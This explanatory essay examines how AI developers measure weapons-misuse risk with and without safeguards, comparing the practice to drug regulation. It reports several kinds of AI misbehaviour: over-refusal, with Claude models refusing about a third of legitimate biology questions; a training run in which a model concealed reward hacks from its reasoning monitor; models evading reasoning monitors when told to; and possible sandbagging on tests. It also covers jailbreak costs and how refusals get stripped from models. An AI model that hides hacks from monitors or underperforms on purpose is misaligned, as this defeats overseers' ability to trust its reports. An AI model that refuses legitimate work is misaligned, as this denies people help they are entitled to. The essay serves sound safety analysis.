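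OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to trick the model into helping them, without the classifiers that form the outer layer of safeguards. It explains that the results measure only one layer and that the classifiers make a successful attack much harder. The results are useful for judging the model's training, but they don't measure the unmitigated risk, because the model still refuses, or the residual risk, because real users also face the classifiers.

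OpenAI did include the outer layer in some tests. It tested the model's behaviour towards users under 18 with its protections for that age group switched on. It also ran a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with and without "safety context", a system that combines warning signs from several conversations. This before-and-after comparison shows what a single safeguard adds to a model that already has trained refusals.

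OpenAI warns that it chose many of the prompts because earlier models had handled them badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A drug company that tested a safety measure only on its most difficult patients would have to give a similar warning. Readers can use the results to compare models, but they can't put them into the residual risk formula without adjustment.

The clearest comparison of safeguard layers comes from an outside evaluator, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several versions of the model with different safeguards. One test measured whether an AI agent could get around the checks that DNA synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders.

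| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Classifiers off, early version | 2% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| All production safeguards on | 100% |

The version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on this test, slightly below the 72.8% GPT-6 Astra scored without safeguards. With all production safeguards on, the model gave no help. The model's results with and without safeguards are a proper before-and-after pair, and they would have reassured anyone who accepted that the classifiers worked.

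They would also have hidden a serious weakness. In the early version, almost all the protection came from the classifiers. The model itself would have refused only about two of every 100 of these requests that got past them. SecureBio had found that earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused every request on this test even with the classifiers off, so the model's own refusals had got much worse. The production version refused 100% of requests both before and after OpenAI fixed the fault, so nobody could have found it by testing only that version.

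SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, 11 days before the public release. This is a strong example of disclosure leading to a repair. The 100% result for the updated version needs some caution because OpenAI made the change after hearing about this test. The result can't show how much the model's behaviour improved on requests that SecureBio had not tried.

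SecureBio also asked the model difficult questions about practical virology. An early version with the classifiers off got about 61% right, compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio excluded questions the model refused, so the score measures how accurate the model's answers are rather than how much help an ordinary user could get.

### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two are one model with stricter safeguards for the public and looser ones for vetted users. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only snapshot taken partway through training.

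The card covers three levels of protection, and Anthropic states which version it used for each test. But it describes those levels inconsistently. Anthropic writes in one passage that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards", but elsewhere it calls the safeguards more permissive and reports that Mythos refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Even the helpful-only snapshot occasionally refused biology tasks or performed below its ability on them, though Anthropic thinks this did not affect its conclusions.

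For cybersecurity, Anthropic reports Mythos 5.1's abilities only with safeguards off. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's usual defences. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

Anthropic reports no matching results for Fable 5.1, explaining that the classifiers fired consistently on all these tests. When they fire, most versions of the product pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and gives attackers no additional help.

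This inference is reasonable for the tests but harder to extend to everything a user might do. Anthropic deliberately lets all Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities, which defenders need to do and attackers can also do. Users presumably get the new model's help with that work. The inference also assumes that nobody gets past the classifiers. Anthropic tested their robustness separately and reports that a jailbreak is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The "after" result therefore combines an argument about what happens when the classifiers work with a set of attacks that test how often they fail.

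For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic asks two questions. One is whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make a known type of weapon. The other is whether it could replace the rare experts needed to create a new type. To answer the first, Anthropic took several results from the helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have lowered the scores:

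- On two long tasks about obtaining a virus, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.
- On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for experts.
- On a test of evading DNA screening, it met all the criteria for one of ten viruses. Even Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all ten.
- Biology experts who tried to plan an attack with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means that it saved an expert meaningful time.

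Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the first threshold, and the company applies safeguards as if it had. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not crossed the second threshold, because the model made mistakes that only an expert would catch and rarely produced new ideas.

The conservative approach is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to know the "before" result. Anthropic writes that once it has the necessary safeguards in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves effort and makes sense for the release decision, but it resembles the way Janssen removes a risk from a drug's risk management plan once doctors have learned to manage it. As safeguards become routine, developers may publish less about what those safeguards protect against.

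In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews these documents in detail, makes a related complaint about the next card in the series. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the second biological threshold, but wants to know what score would have shown that it had. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If Anthropic has not said in advance what result would change its conclusion, readers can see the numbers rise without knowing how close the model is to the threshold. The EMA asks drug companies to set such thresholds before they evaluate a safety measure, for much the same reason.

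Anthropic sometimes publishes both results for one test. For Claude Opus 5, it tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run one on its own, and the finished model refused to take part. This is the safest of the four combinations in Bowen and colleagues' table. On the same kind of test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of concern. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets.

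An "after" result also applies to a particular version of the safeguards, which developers can change at any time. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic revised its biology classifiers to let more requests through. It still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable for their research. Such a change can alter both the residual risk and the benefits people give up to reduce it, but it does not affect the "before" result.

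### Statements of the remaining risk

To get from test results to a statement of residual risk, someone has to judge how likely a disaster is, given what the model can do, how well the safeguards work and who might attack them. Anthropic states this judgement explicitly in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, where it describes the remaining catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "low, but still not negligible". It also rates as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

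These ratings are verbal, with no probabilities, so "low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. Anthropic also gives no matching rating for the biological risk without safeguards. Readers learn that the model may be able to help someone make a weapon and that the risk is low with safeguards, but not how much of the reduction Anthropic attributes to the safeguards.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised to be transparent about "what risks remain". In the safety overview of its system card, it names some specific weaknesses. For example, OpenAI monitors the model partly by reading its written reasoning, and when testers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This is more informative than a general assurance, but the overview doesn't rate the overall risk that remains.

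| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Results without safeguards | Yes, but many are for a model that still has its trained refusals | Yes, from a helpful-only snapshot or from Mythos 5.1 |
| Results with safeguards | Yes, for some tests | Yes, including attacks on Fable's cyber classifiers |
| Both on the same test | Yes, for conversations about self-harm and violence | Not for cyber abilities, where Anthropic infers Fable's performance |
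| Statement of residual risk | Specific weaknesses, with no overall rating in the safety overview | "Low, but still not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons; "low" for misalignment |

Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports that cover all its models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes how the August 2026 edition covers the models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the overall level of risk for each threat. The edition also separates absolute risk from marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's models add given that other companies' models exist. A developer could truthfully report a low marginal risk while the absolute risk was high. Drug regulators make a similar comparison when they ask what other treatments patients already have.

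The August report also shows how an "after" judgement can be wrong even if the safeguard works. Anthropic first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from then until April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Once Anthropic disclosed the problem, it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than low.

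In the earlier formula, this was a failure of coverage. No test of the classifiers would have revealed it, because they did not run on these conversations. The number of conversations does not measure the uncovered risk, since the company's contractors may be much less likely than strangers to want a weapon. But for 11 months, anyone who relied on Anthropic's test results and assumed the classifiers were always running would have underestimated the residual risk.

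## How are a model's "before" and "after" results measured?

A drug's results before and after safeguards can be measured in the same unit, such as cases of harm per 10,000 patients. For an AI model, "before" tests usually measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, while "after" tests measure how hard it is to get around the safeguards. Both kinds of test tend to make the model look safer than it is, because testers can miss abilities and ways around the safeguards.

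### Getting a model to do its best

To measure what a model can do, testers need a "helpful-only" version, which has been trained not to refuse. Bowen and colleagues say this version should, at a minimum, carry out every request it can and be at least as capable as the released model on uncontroversial subjects, where neither version refuses. If it does worse than the released model at ordinary chemistry, the training that removed its refusals has probably damaged it, and its score on weapons chemistry will also be too low.

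A few dozen examples of harmful requests with helpful answers are sometimes enough to undo the safety training that makes a model refuse, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers.

To draw out the model's full ability, testers try different prompts, give the model tools such as a search engine, or train it further on the task. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what these systems can do depends on context, prompting, and the tools and other systems they connect to. A score therefore applies to the model with the particular prompts and tools used in the test. If someone builds better tools a year later, the old score will understate what the same model can do.

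Testers can also miss an ability because nobody has written a test for it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. The ability matters for safety because developers monitor models partly by reading their reasoning. The relevant benchmark did not exist when Google released the model, so the ability went unnoticed.

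### Comparing the model with people

A score of 61% on virology questions is hard to interpret without knowing how people score on them. Developers therefore compare models with human experts, and the comparison depends on the conditions the experts worked under. In most of the expert comparisons used in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues. Experts with more time and help from colleagues would presumably score higher.

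An uplift study measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Zhang and colleagues recruited people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on coding tasks either with AI or with only the internet. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

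These participants used models that still had safeguards, so the study measured uplift "after" safeguards. Of these participants, 89.6% said they had little difficulty getting information that could be put to harmful use. The researchers would have needed a third group with helpful-only models to find out how much the safeguards had reduced uplift.

Some studies come closer to real laboratory work, which takes manual skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned novices to AI or the internet and had them carry out five tasks in a laboratory. Together, the tasks modelled a method for producing viruses from genetic material. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates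 from such different designs. It also recommends separate estimates for different kinds of user, because someone working alone mainly gains information and troubleshooting help, while an organised group has the skills and equipment to act on it.

Small studies can mislead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared two models, Beam and Kimi K3 Max Reasoning, by giving each to ten people without science backgrounds. The participants had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The average score was 6.6 with Kimi and 0.4 with Beam. But eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, so the Kimi average came entirely from two people.

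The report acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The study can't support that conclusion either. No participants worked with the internet alone, so there was no baseline for measuring uplift. And if one participant out of ten scores above zero, the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

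### Why the "before" result is a minimum

Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than novices did using them. The participants did not get the most out of the models, and people with more practice using AI would probably have gained more. On one benchmark, the researchers scored a model's refusals as zero when they tested it alone. This is reasonable for measuring what a user would get, but it gives refusals the same score as wrong answers, so it can understate what the model knows.

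Models may also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI has published excerpts of reasoning in which a model, given an impossible coding task, considered whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its answer. A model that suspected it was being tested for dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly. Developers now look for this, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of CBRN risks.

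A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. If a model solves a problem without having seen the answer, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also not have elicited it well, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

However, a test score gives a minimum for the model's ability, not for the harm people would do with it. A plan that graders rate highly may fail in a laboratory, and most people who could misuse a model don't want to. The harm could therefore be lower than the score suggests, even if the score understates the model's ability.

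### When there is no "before" model

Some safeguards shape a model from the start of its training. For example, a developer can remove documents about weapons from the training data so that the model never learns what is in them. The developer can't switch this safeguard off afterwards, so getting a "before" result would mean training a second model on the unfiltered data, which is extremely expensive for a frontier model. Training a model for several goals at once also leaves no earlier version to test, but in that case the developer can make a helpful-only version.

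One option is to treat the filtered data as part of the product's design and to test the filtered model with its refusals removed. This shows what someone who stole the model would get, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people can get around filtering by supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt or through further training. A model may also work out something dangerous by combining harmless facts. Developers can also try to remove specific knowledge after training, but this "unlearning" may be reversible with a small set of examples.

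A fair "before" test of a model trained on filtered data would give it relevant documents and try retraining it. Otherwise, evaluators would be treating the filter's effect as permanent when someone may be able to overcome it.

Developers test the closest version they have to an unprotected model. Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot and OpenAI's model without classifiers leave out different safeguards, so their "before" results have different baselines. Medicines regulators use ordinary medical practice as a fairly consistent baseline. AI developers have no such convention, so a "before" result is hard to use unless they list which safeguards were absent.

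### Measuring the safeguards

The simplest "after" measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. In its model card for Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) reports the reverse, the share that the model answers. The company also adds jailbreak templates, ready-made wordings meant to trick a model, to requests Grok had refused and checks whether it then answers them. xAI found that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even with these templates added. This result covers only the requests and templates xAI tested, and a real attacker can write new ones.

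A refusal rate also rewards indiscriminate caution. A model that refused everything would score 100%. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about a third of the legitimate biology questions in one test set (33.1% and 32.0%), while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. To see whether a system can tell risky questions from harmless ones, Mahato pairs questions on the same topic and computes

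selectivity = share of risky questions it acts on − share of harmless questions it acts on

In one experiment, Claude Opus by itself had a selectivity of 55.3 percentage points. When Mahato added a separate filter after the model, one filter lowered the figure by 4.3 points and another left it unchanged. Someone who saw only the final answers might have attributed Claude's own selectivity to the filters.

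Systems can also add a warning or delete part of an answer instead of refusing. Counting these interventions doesn't show how much useful information got through. Mahato tried to measure this with automated judges, but no judge that scored all the criteria together met the standards set in advance.

The Frontier Model Forum describes further tests of individual safeguards. For a classifier, developers can measure recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, and precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Recall on realistic attacks would come closest to the "effectiveness where applied" in the residual risk formula. The Forum also recommends testing the safeguards together, because safeguards that work separately may fail in combination.

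### What "no bypass found" supports

In red-teaming, people who know the subject or are good at tricking models try to defeat the safeguards. The result depends on who they are, how long they have, and what they know about the system. Three generalists with an afternoon may find nothing where a specialist would succeed within a week, so the report should state how much time and expertise the testers had.

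Suppose a red team works for 1,000 hours and finds no bypass. If bypasses turn up at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of this result is e^(−1000λ). It falls to 5% when λ is about 0.003, or three bypasses per 1,000 hours. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than that. But if the rate were exactly that high, equally skilled attackers would have these chances of finding at least one bypass:

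| Attackers' total effort | Chance of at least one bypass |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 3% |
| 100 hours | 26% |
| 1,000 hours | 95% |

The result is therefore good evidence that one person is unlikely to succeed in a day, but it gives almost no evidence that a large group would fail if it worked for as long as the red team did. The chances of success would be higher still for more skilled attackers and for attackers who learned from each other's failures.

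The Frontier Model Forum reports that one set of Anthropic's classifiers withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming aimed at universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most forbidden questions. This is strong evidence that the classifiers can withstand an individual attacker, but much weaker evidence that they can withstand the whole internet. Together, a popular model's users can spend thousands of hours with it in a few minutes, although few of them will be trying to jailbreak it.

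Bug bounties, in which a developer pays outsiders who report a bypass, bring in more people and a wider range of skills. However, the developer may not know how many people tried or for how long, so it is hard to estimate a bypass rate from an absence of reports. Whether people report a bypass also depends on the reward, because someone who finds a valuable one may prefer to use or sell it.

After release, the developer can monitor how people use the model. A classifier that checks one request at a time may miss a harmful project if the user splits it into innocent-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts. The Forum notes that developers can find such patterns later in stored logs, but users may not want companies to keep their conversations. Monitoring counts only the misuse that someone recognises, much as the adverse reaction reports on starch covered only the harm that doctors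 connected to the infusion.

### Two results in different units

Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot scored 0.81 on a long task about obtaining a virus. If the protected model refused 99% of harmful requests, we couldn't subtract one figure from the other, because the score measures the quality of the work and the refusal rate is a share of requests.

Multiplying 0.81 by the remaining 1% would be just as misleading, because it would assume that every attacker asks once and gives up. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and might then get the model's full help. For a similar reason, Mahato measures usefulness, refusals and hazardous knowledge separately, and does not claim that any of these measures shows a reduction in biological risk.

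To put both results on one scale, testers have to measure the same outcome with both versions of the model. SecureBio did this with an AI agent and a DNA-screening task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon that did it with people. In the study, 527 non-experts, most with some relevant education, planned fictional attacks. Some worked with a pre-release model from the start, some had only ordinary internet search, and some planned with search on one day and revised their plans with the model on another. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether the model had helped.

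The researchers counted uplift as material if the model improved at least one aspect of the plans by 10% or more of the grading scale and the improvement was statistically significant. The model had to meet both conditions for plans people wrote from scratch and for plans they revised. The table shows the results before Amazon added safeguards against the problems the study found.

| Type of attack | Model's instructions rated expert-level or better | Experts' estimated chance that an assisted plan would succeed in delivery | Material uplift |
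|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The model gave expert-level instructions about equally often for chemical and radiological attacks, but only the radiological plans met the test for uplift, a difference that a capability score alone would not have shown.

Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters. When the researchers repeated the test within the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This comparison is probably the closest AI equivalent to measuring a drug's harm with and without a precaution, because both results measure how well people performed.

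In their conclusion, Gupta and colleagues report that the model passed the retest but not how much uplift remained. That amount matters because a model can pass narrowly. The number of participants matters too, since uplift of the same size is less likely to reach statistical significance in a smaller retest. Amazon also chose participants for their limited scientific knowledge rather than for skill at defeating safeguards, so the retest is better evidence about ordinary novices than about determined attackers.

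Even a shared scale of this kind does not count actual injuries. Nobody carried out the plans, and experts guessed the chances of success. In its report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google described its estimates of harm from CBRN misuse as highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, and used them mainly to decide which scenarios deserved attention. With natalizumab, by contrast, just three cases were enough for a rough estimate of the rate.

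### A better score that hid the behaviour

An "after" result can also improve while the behaviour gets worse. Google described such a case in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. It concerned reward hacking, in which a model in training takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally been acting on a model's written reasoning as well. Cheng quotes the figures from the safety report:

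| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the model's reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the model's solutions | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model had learned to talk about hacks less while apparently using more of them. If hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking in the solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

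These figures come from a small training run outside any production model, so they don't describe how Argon behaves. The penalty does seem to have caused the change in wording, because in a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result from a separate experiment with openly available models, using a different penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

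The fentanyl programme had a similar weakness, since the surveys of prescribers were reassuring despite problems visible in the insurance claims. In both cases, someone found the problem by checking a second source, which for Google was the solutions themselves. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning should therefore also disclose whether training ever penalised what the model wrote in that reasoning.

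## What is the "after" result worth if safeguards can be removed or bypassed?

An "after" result describes a model with its safeguards in force, so it matters how many of those safeguards a user faces. Some people bypass a safeguard while it is still in place, and others remove it from the model or the system. Which of these they can do depends mostly on how they access the model.

### Four forms of access

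A user of a monitored API faces every safeguard: the model's trained refusals, the classifiers around it and account monitoring. The developer can also fix a weakness for all users at once. The "after" result is the right one for this kind of access, provided skilled attackers took part in the tests.

Some attackers will still get past safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models and their safeguards, often with the developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried. With these jailbreaks, they got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The "after" result therefore describes how hard it is to bypass the safeguards, and an attacker who does so gets the capabilities described by the "before" result.

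Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The customer supplies the data, and the developer trains a separate version and hosts it. The developer can still filter requests and close accounts, but the model's trained refusals may not survive the fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that customers can override a hosted model's refusals in this way. Even harmless training data can weaken them by accident. An "after" result for the standard model doesn't cover the customer's version, so the developer needs a new result, preferably from testing a version that has lost its refusals and is protected only by outer safeguards such as request filters.

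Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring. The thief can then train away the model's refusals, so the "before" result describes what the thief can do with it. The risk also depends on the chance of a theft, which varies with the company's security and which neither result measures. A thief may keep the copy private, which would keep the number of users small.

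When a model's weights are open, people can get them without stealing them. The "before" result is again the relevant one, but it may underestimate the risk. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from the weights. Such a group could remove refusals and also add abilities through further training, so its version might do more than an ordinary helpful-only model.

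| Form of access | Safeguards still in force | Result that describes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored API | Trained refusals, classifiers, account monitoring, later repairs | "After", if skilled attackers took part in the tests |
| API with fine-tuning | Classifiers, account monitoring and later repairs, but refusals only if they survive the customer's training | A new "after" result for fine-tuned versions |
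| Stolen weights | Only what the thief cannot easily train away | "Before", together with the chance of theft |
| Open weights | Only what users cannot easily train away | "Before", plus whatever further training can add |

### Skilled attackers and average bypass rates

The basic formula for residual risk used a single figure for a measure's effectiveness. That works if the measure fails about equally often for dangerous and harmless cases. That is probably not the case with deliberate misuse, because the people who are best at getting past a safeguard may also be those who can do the most harm with the model's answers.

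Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to seriously misuse a model, and 20 would succeed without safeguards. Skilled people make 50 of the attempts, including 15 of those 20. They get past the safeguards 40% of the time, and everyone else does 1% of the time.

| | Skilled | Unskilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that would succeed without safeguards | 15 | 5 | 20 |
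| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 40% | 1% | 2.95% on average |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| Successes to expect with safeguards | 6 | 0.05 | 6.05 |

A developer who multiplied the 20 successes by the average bypass rate of 2.95% would expect 0.59 successes. The true figure is about ten times as high. To get it, we have to apply each group's bypass rate to that group's share of the harm:

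residual risk = sum over groups of (unmitigated risk from the group × the group's bypass rate)

In this example, that is 15 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.01 = 6.05. The safeguards stop 97% of the attempts but prevent only 70% of the harm. Making them perfect against unskilled users would leave 6 successes, while halving the skilled users' bypass rate would leave about 3. A developer that tracks only its average refusal rate could easily choose the first improvement, because it would prevent almost as many bypasses as the second (9.5 compared with 10).

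This is the same correction as for the frail patients who missed their safety test. A refusal rate and a red-teaming result can't replace each other, because a refusal rate on plainly worded harmful requests mostly measures something like the 1%, while red-teaming by experts measures something like the 40%. Combining the two also requires knowing how much of the unmitigated harm comes from each group of users, so a developer would have to break down its "before" tests by user skill.

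Experts often need less help than novices, so some of the skilled group's 15 successes might have happened without any AI model. If so, the example counts too much harm from that group, because the model's risk should include only the harm it adds. The calculation also assumes that safeguards don't discourage anyone from trying. Even allowing for both points, the average would be accurate only if bypassing safeguards were unrelated to the ability to do harm.

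### Shared failures

A safety measure for a medicine usually fails for one patient or one tablet at a time, whereas a method for bypassing a model's safeguards can work for every user who learns it.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to break the safeguards of four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Some successful attacks used components that a person could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes. Tse and colleagues point out that once a professional team has removed an open-weight model's safeguards and published the altered version, ordinary users can download it and need no skill of their own.

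Suppose the unskilled users in the example learn a method that gets them past the safeguards as often as the skilled users, 40% of the time. The expected number of successes then rises from 6.05 to 8. If somebody publishes a copy of the model with no safeguards, the number rises to 20. Both figures assume there are still 1,000 attempts, but easier access might well lead more people to try.

Shared failure also makes the average a poorer guide to any single year. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a complete bypass becomes public and works for everybody. The long-run average is then 0.95 × 6.05 + 0.05 × 20, or about 6.7 successes a year, only slightly more than the 6.05 without that risk. But in a year when the bypass happens, there are 20. With a drug, thousands of separate failures add up to a fairly steady number of injuries, which a regulator can plan around. An AI developer that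 reports the average without the chance of a complete failure omits the risk that people worry about most.

### Decay

An "after" result also becomes less accurate as attackers learn. Safety measures for medicines can weaken too, as doctors forget their training, but doctors, unlike attackers, are not looking for new ways around the rules. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes two years of safeguard testing at UK AISI, in which attackers developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

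A developer that hosts its model can repair the safeguards, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5. The "after" result for a hosted model may get better or worse over time, so readers need to know when it was measured. The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies people already have, so the protection in those copies can only stay the same or weaken.

Better tools can make an old "before" result too low. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also processed only about 13% as much text to reach the same success rate.

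### Releases that nobody can undo

The FDA could get Opana ER off the market when the evidence no longer supported its sale. A developer can withdraw a hosted model faster, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

No one can recall open weights. The developer can publish a safer version, but someone who wants the dangerous one will keep it. Tse and colleagues note that an update helps only if the people who run the model adopt it.

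This undermines one of the ways medicines regulators handle uncertainty. Natalizumab went on sale before its trials had finished, but its manufacturer could withdraw it when the first brain infections appeared. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it after release, so it needs stronger evidence before releasing it. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower limits on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones, a form of the safety margin also set out in the EU's Code of Practice.

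### The rising cost of a bypass

Safeguards on hosted models still have some value, and the best ones have become much harder to beat. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an already public method. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

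Developers have also reported some progress against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. In company figures collected by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *Second Key Update*, part of the International AI Safety Report, attackers' success rates fell somewhat between models released in April 2024 and July 2025. Attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be just under 7%, so a company could report the same result as a 93% success rate for its defences per try or a 50% success rate over ten tries.

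The improvement is uneven. Davies reports that one model's safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, while others' took about five hours. An "after" result for biology therefore can't be assumed to hold for cybersecurity, nor one company's result for another's. More capable models were not much more robust, which suggests that the gains came from deliberate work on safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes one product of such work, a layered defence at Anthropic that UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI all helped to attack.

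In July 2026, FAR.AI compared how much it would cost to bypass different models' safeguards. Its researchers built a toolkit that combined known techniques into a very large number of attacks, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry or cybersecurity. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one with the same method. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to break. For Grok 4.5, getting harmful information cost $58 for every area they tested, or $24 for cybersecurity alone.

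These prices assume an attacker who does little more than run the toolkit. FAR.AI withheld some attacks, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that someone has found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that got the model to help with cyberattacks. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, which set a minimum price for only one search method.

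The $14,000 figure is less reassuring than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it is the cost of finding a jailbreak, which an attacker pays only once. If 1,000 people shared the method before the developer noticed, it would cost them $14 each. Second, attackers can use another model. Someone who can't get help from Fable 5 could pay $58 to break Grok 4.5, if that model is good enough for the purpose. Similarly, a crush-resistant tablet did little to prevent misuse by people who were willing to take a different opioid.

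The delay may still be worth a great deal. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give defenders time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. Its July 2026 findings give a rough measure of that time for cybersecurity, where the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at roughly half a year, the "before" result for a new closed model is also a forecast of what downloadable models will soon be able to do.

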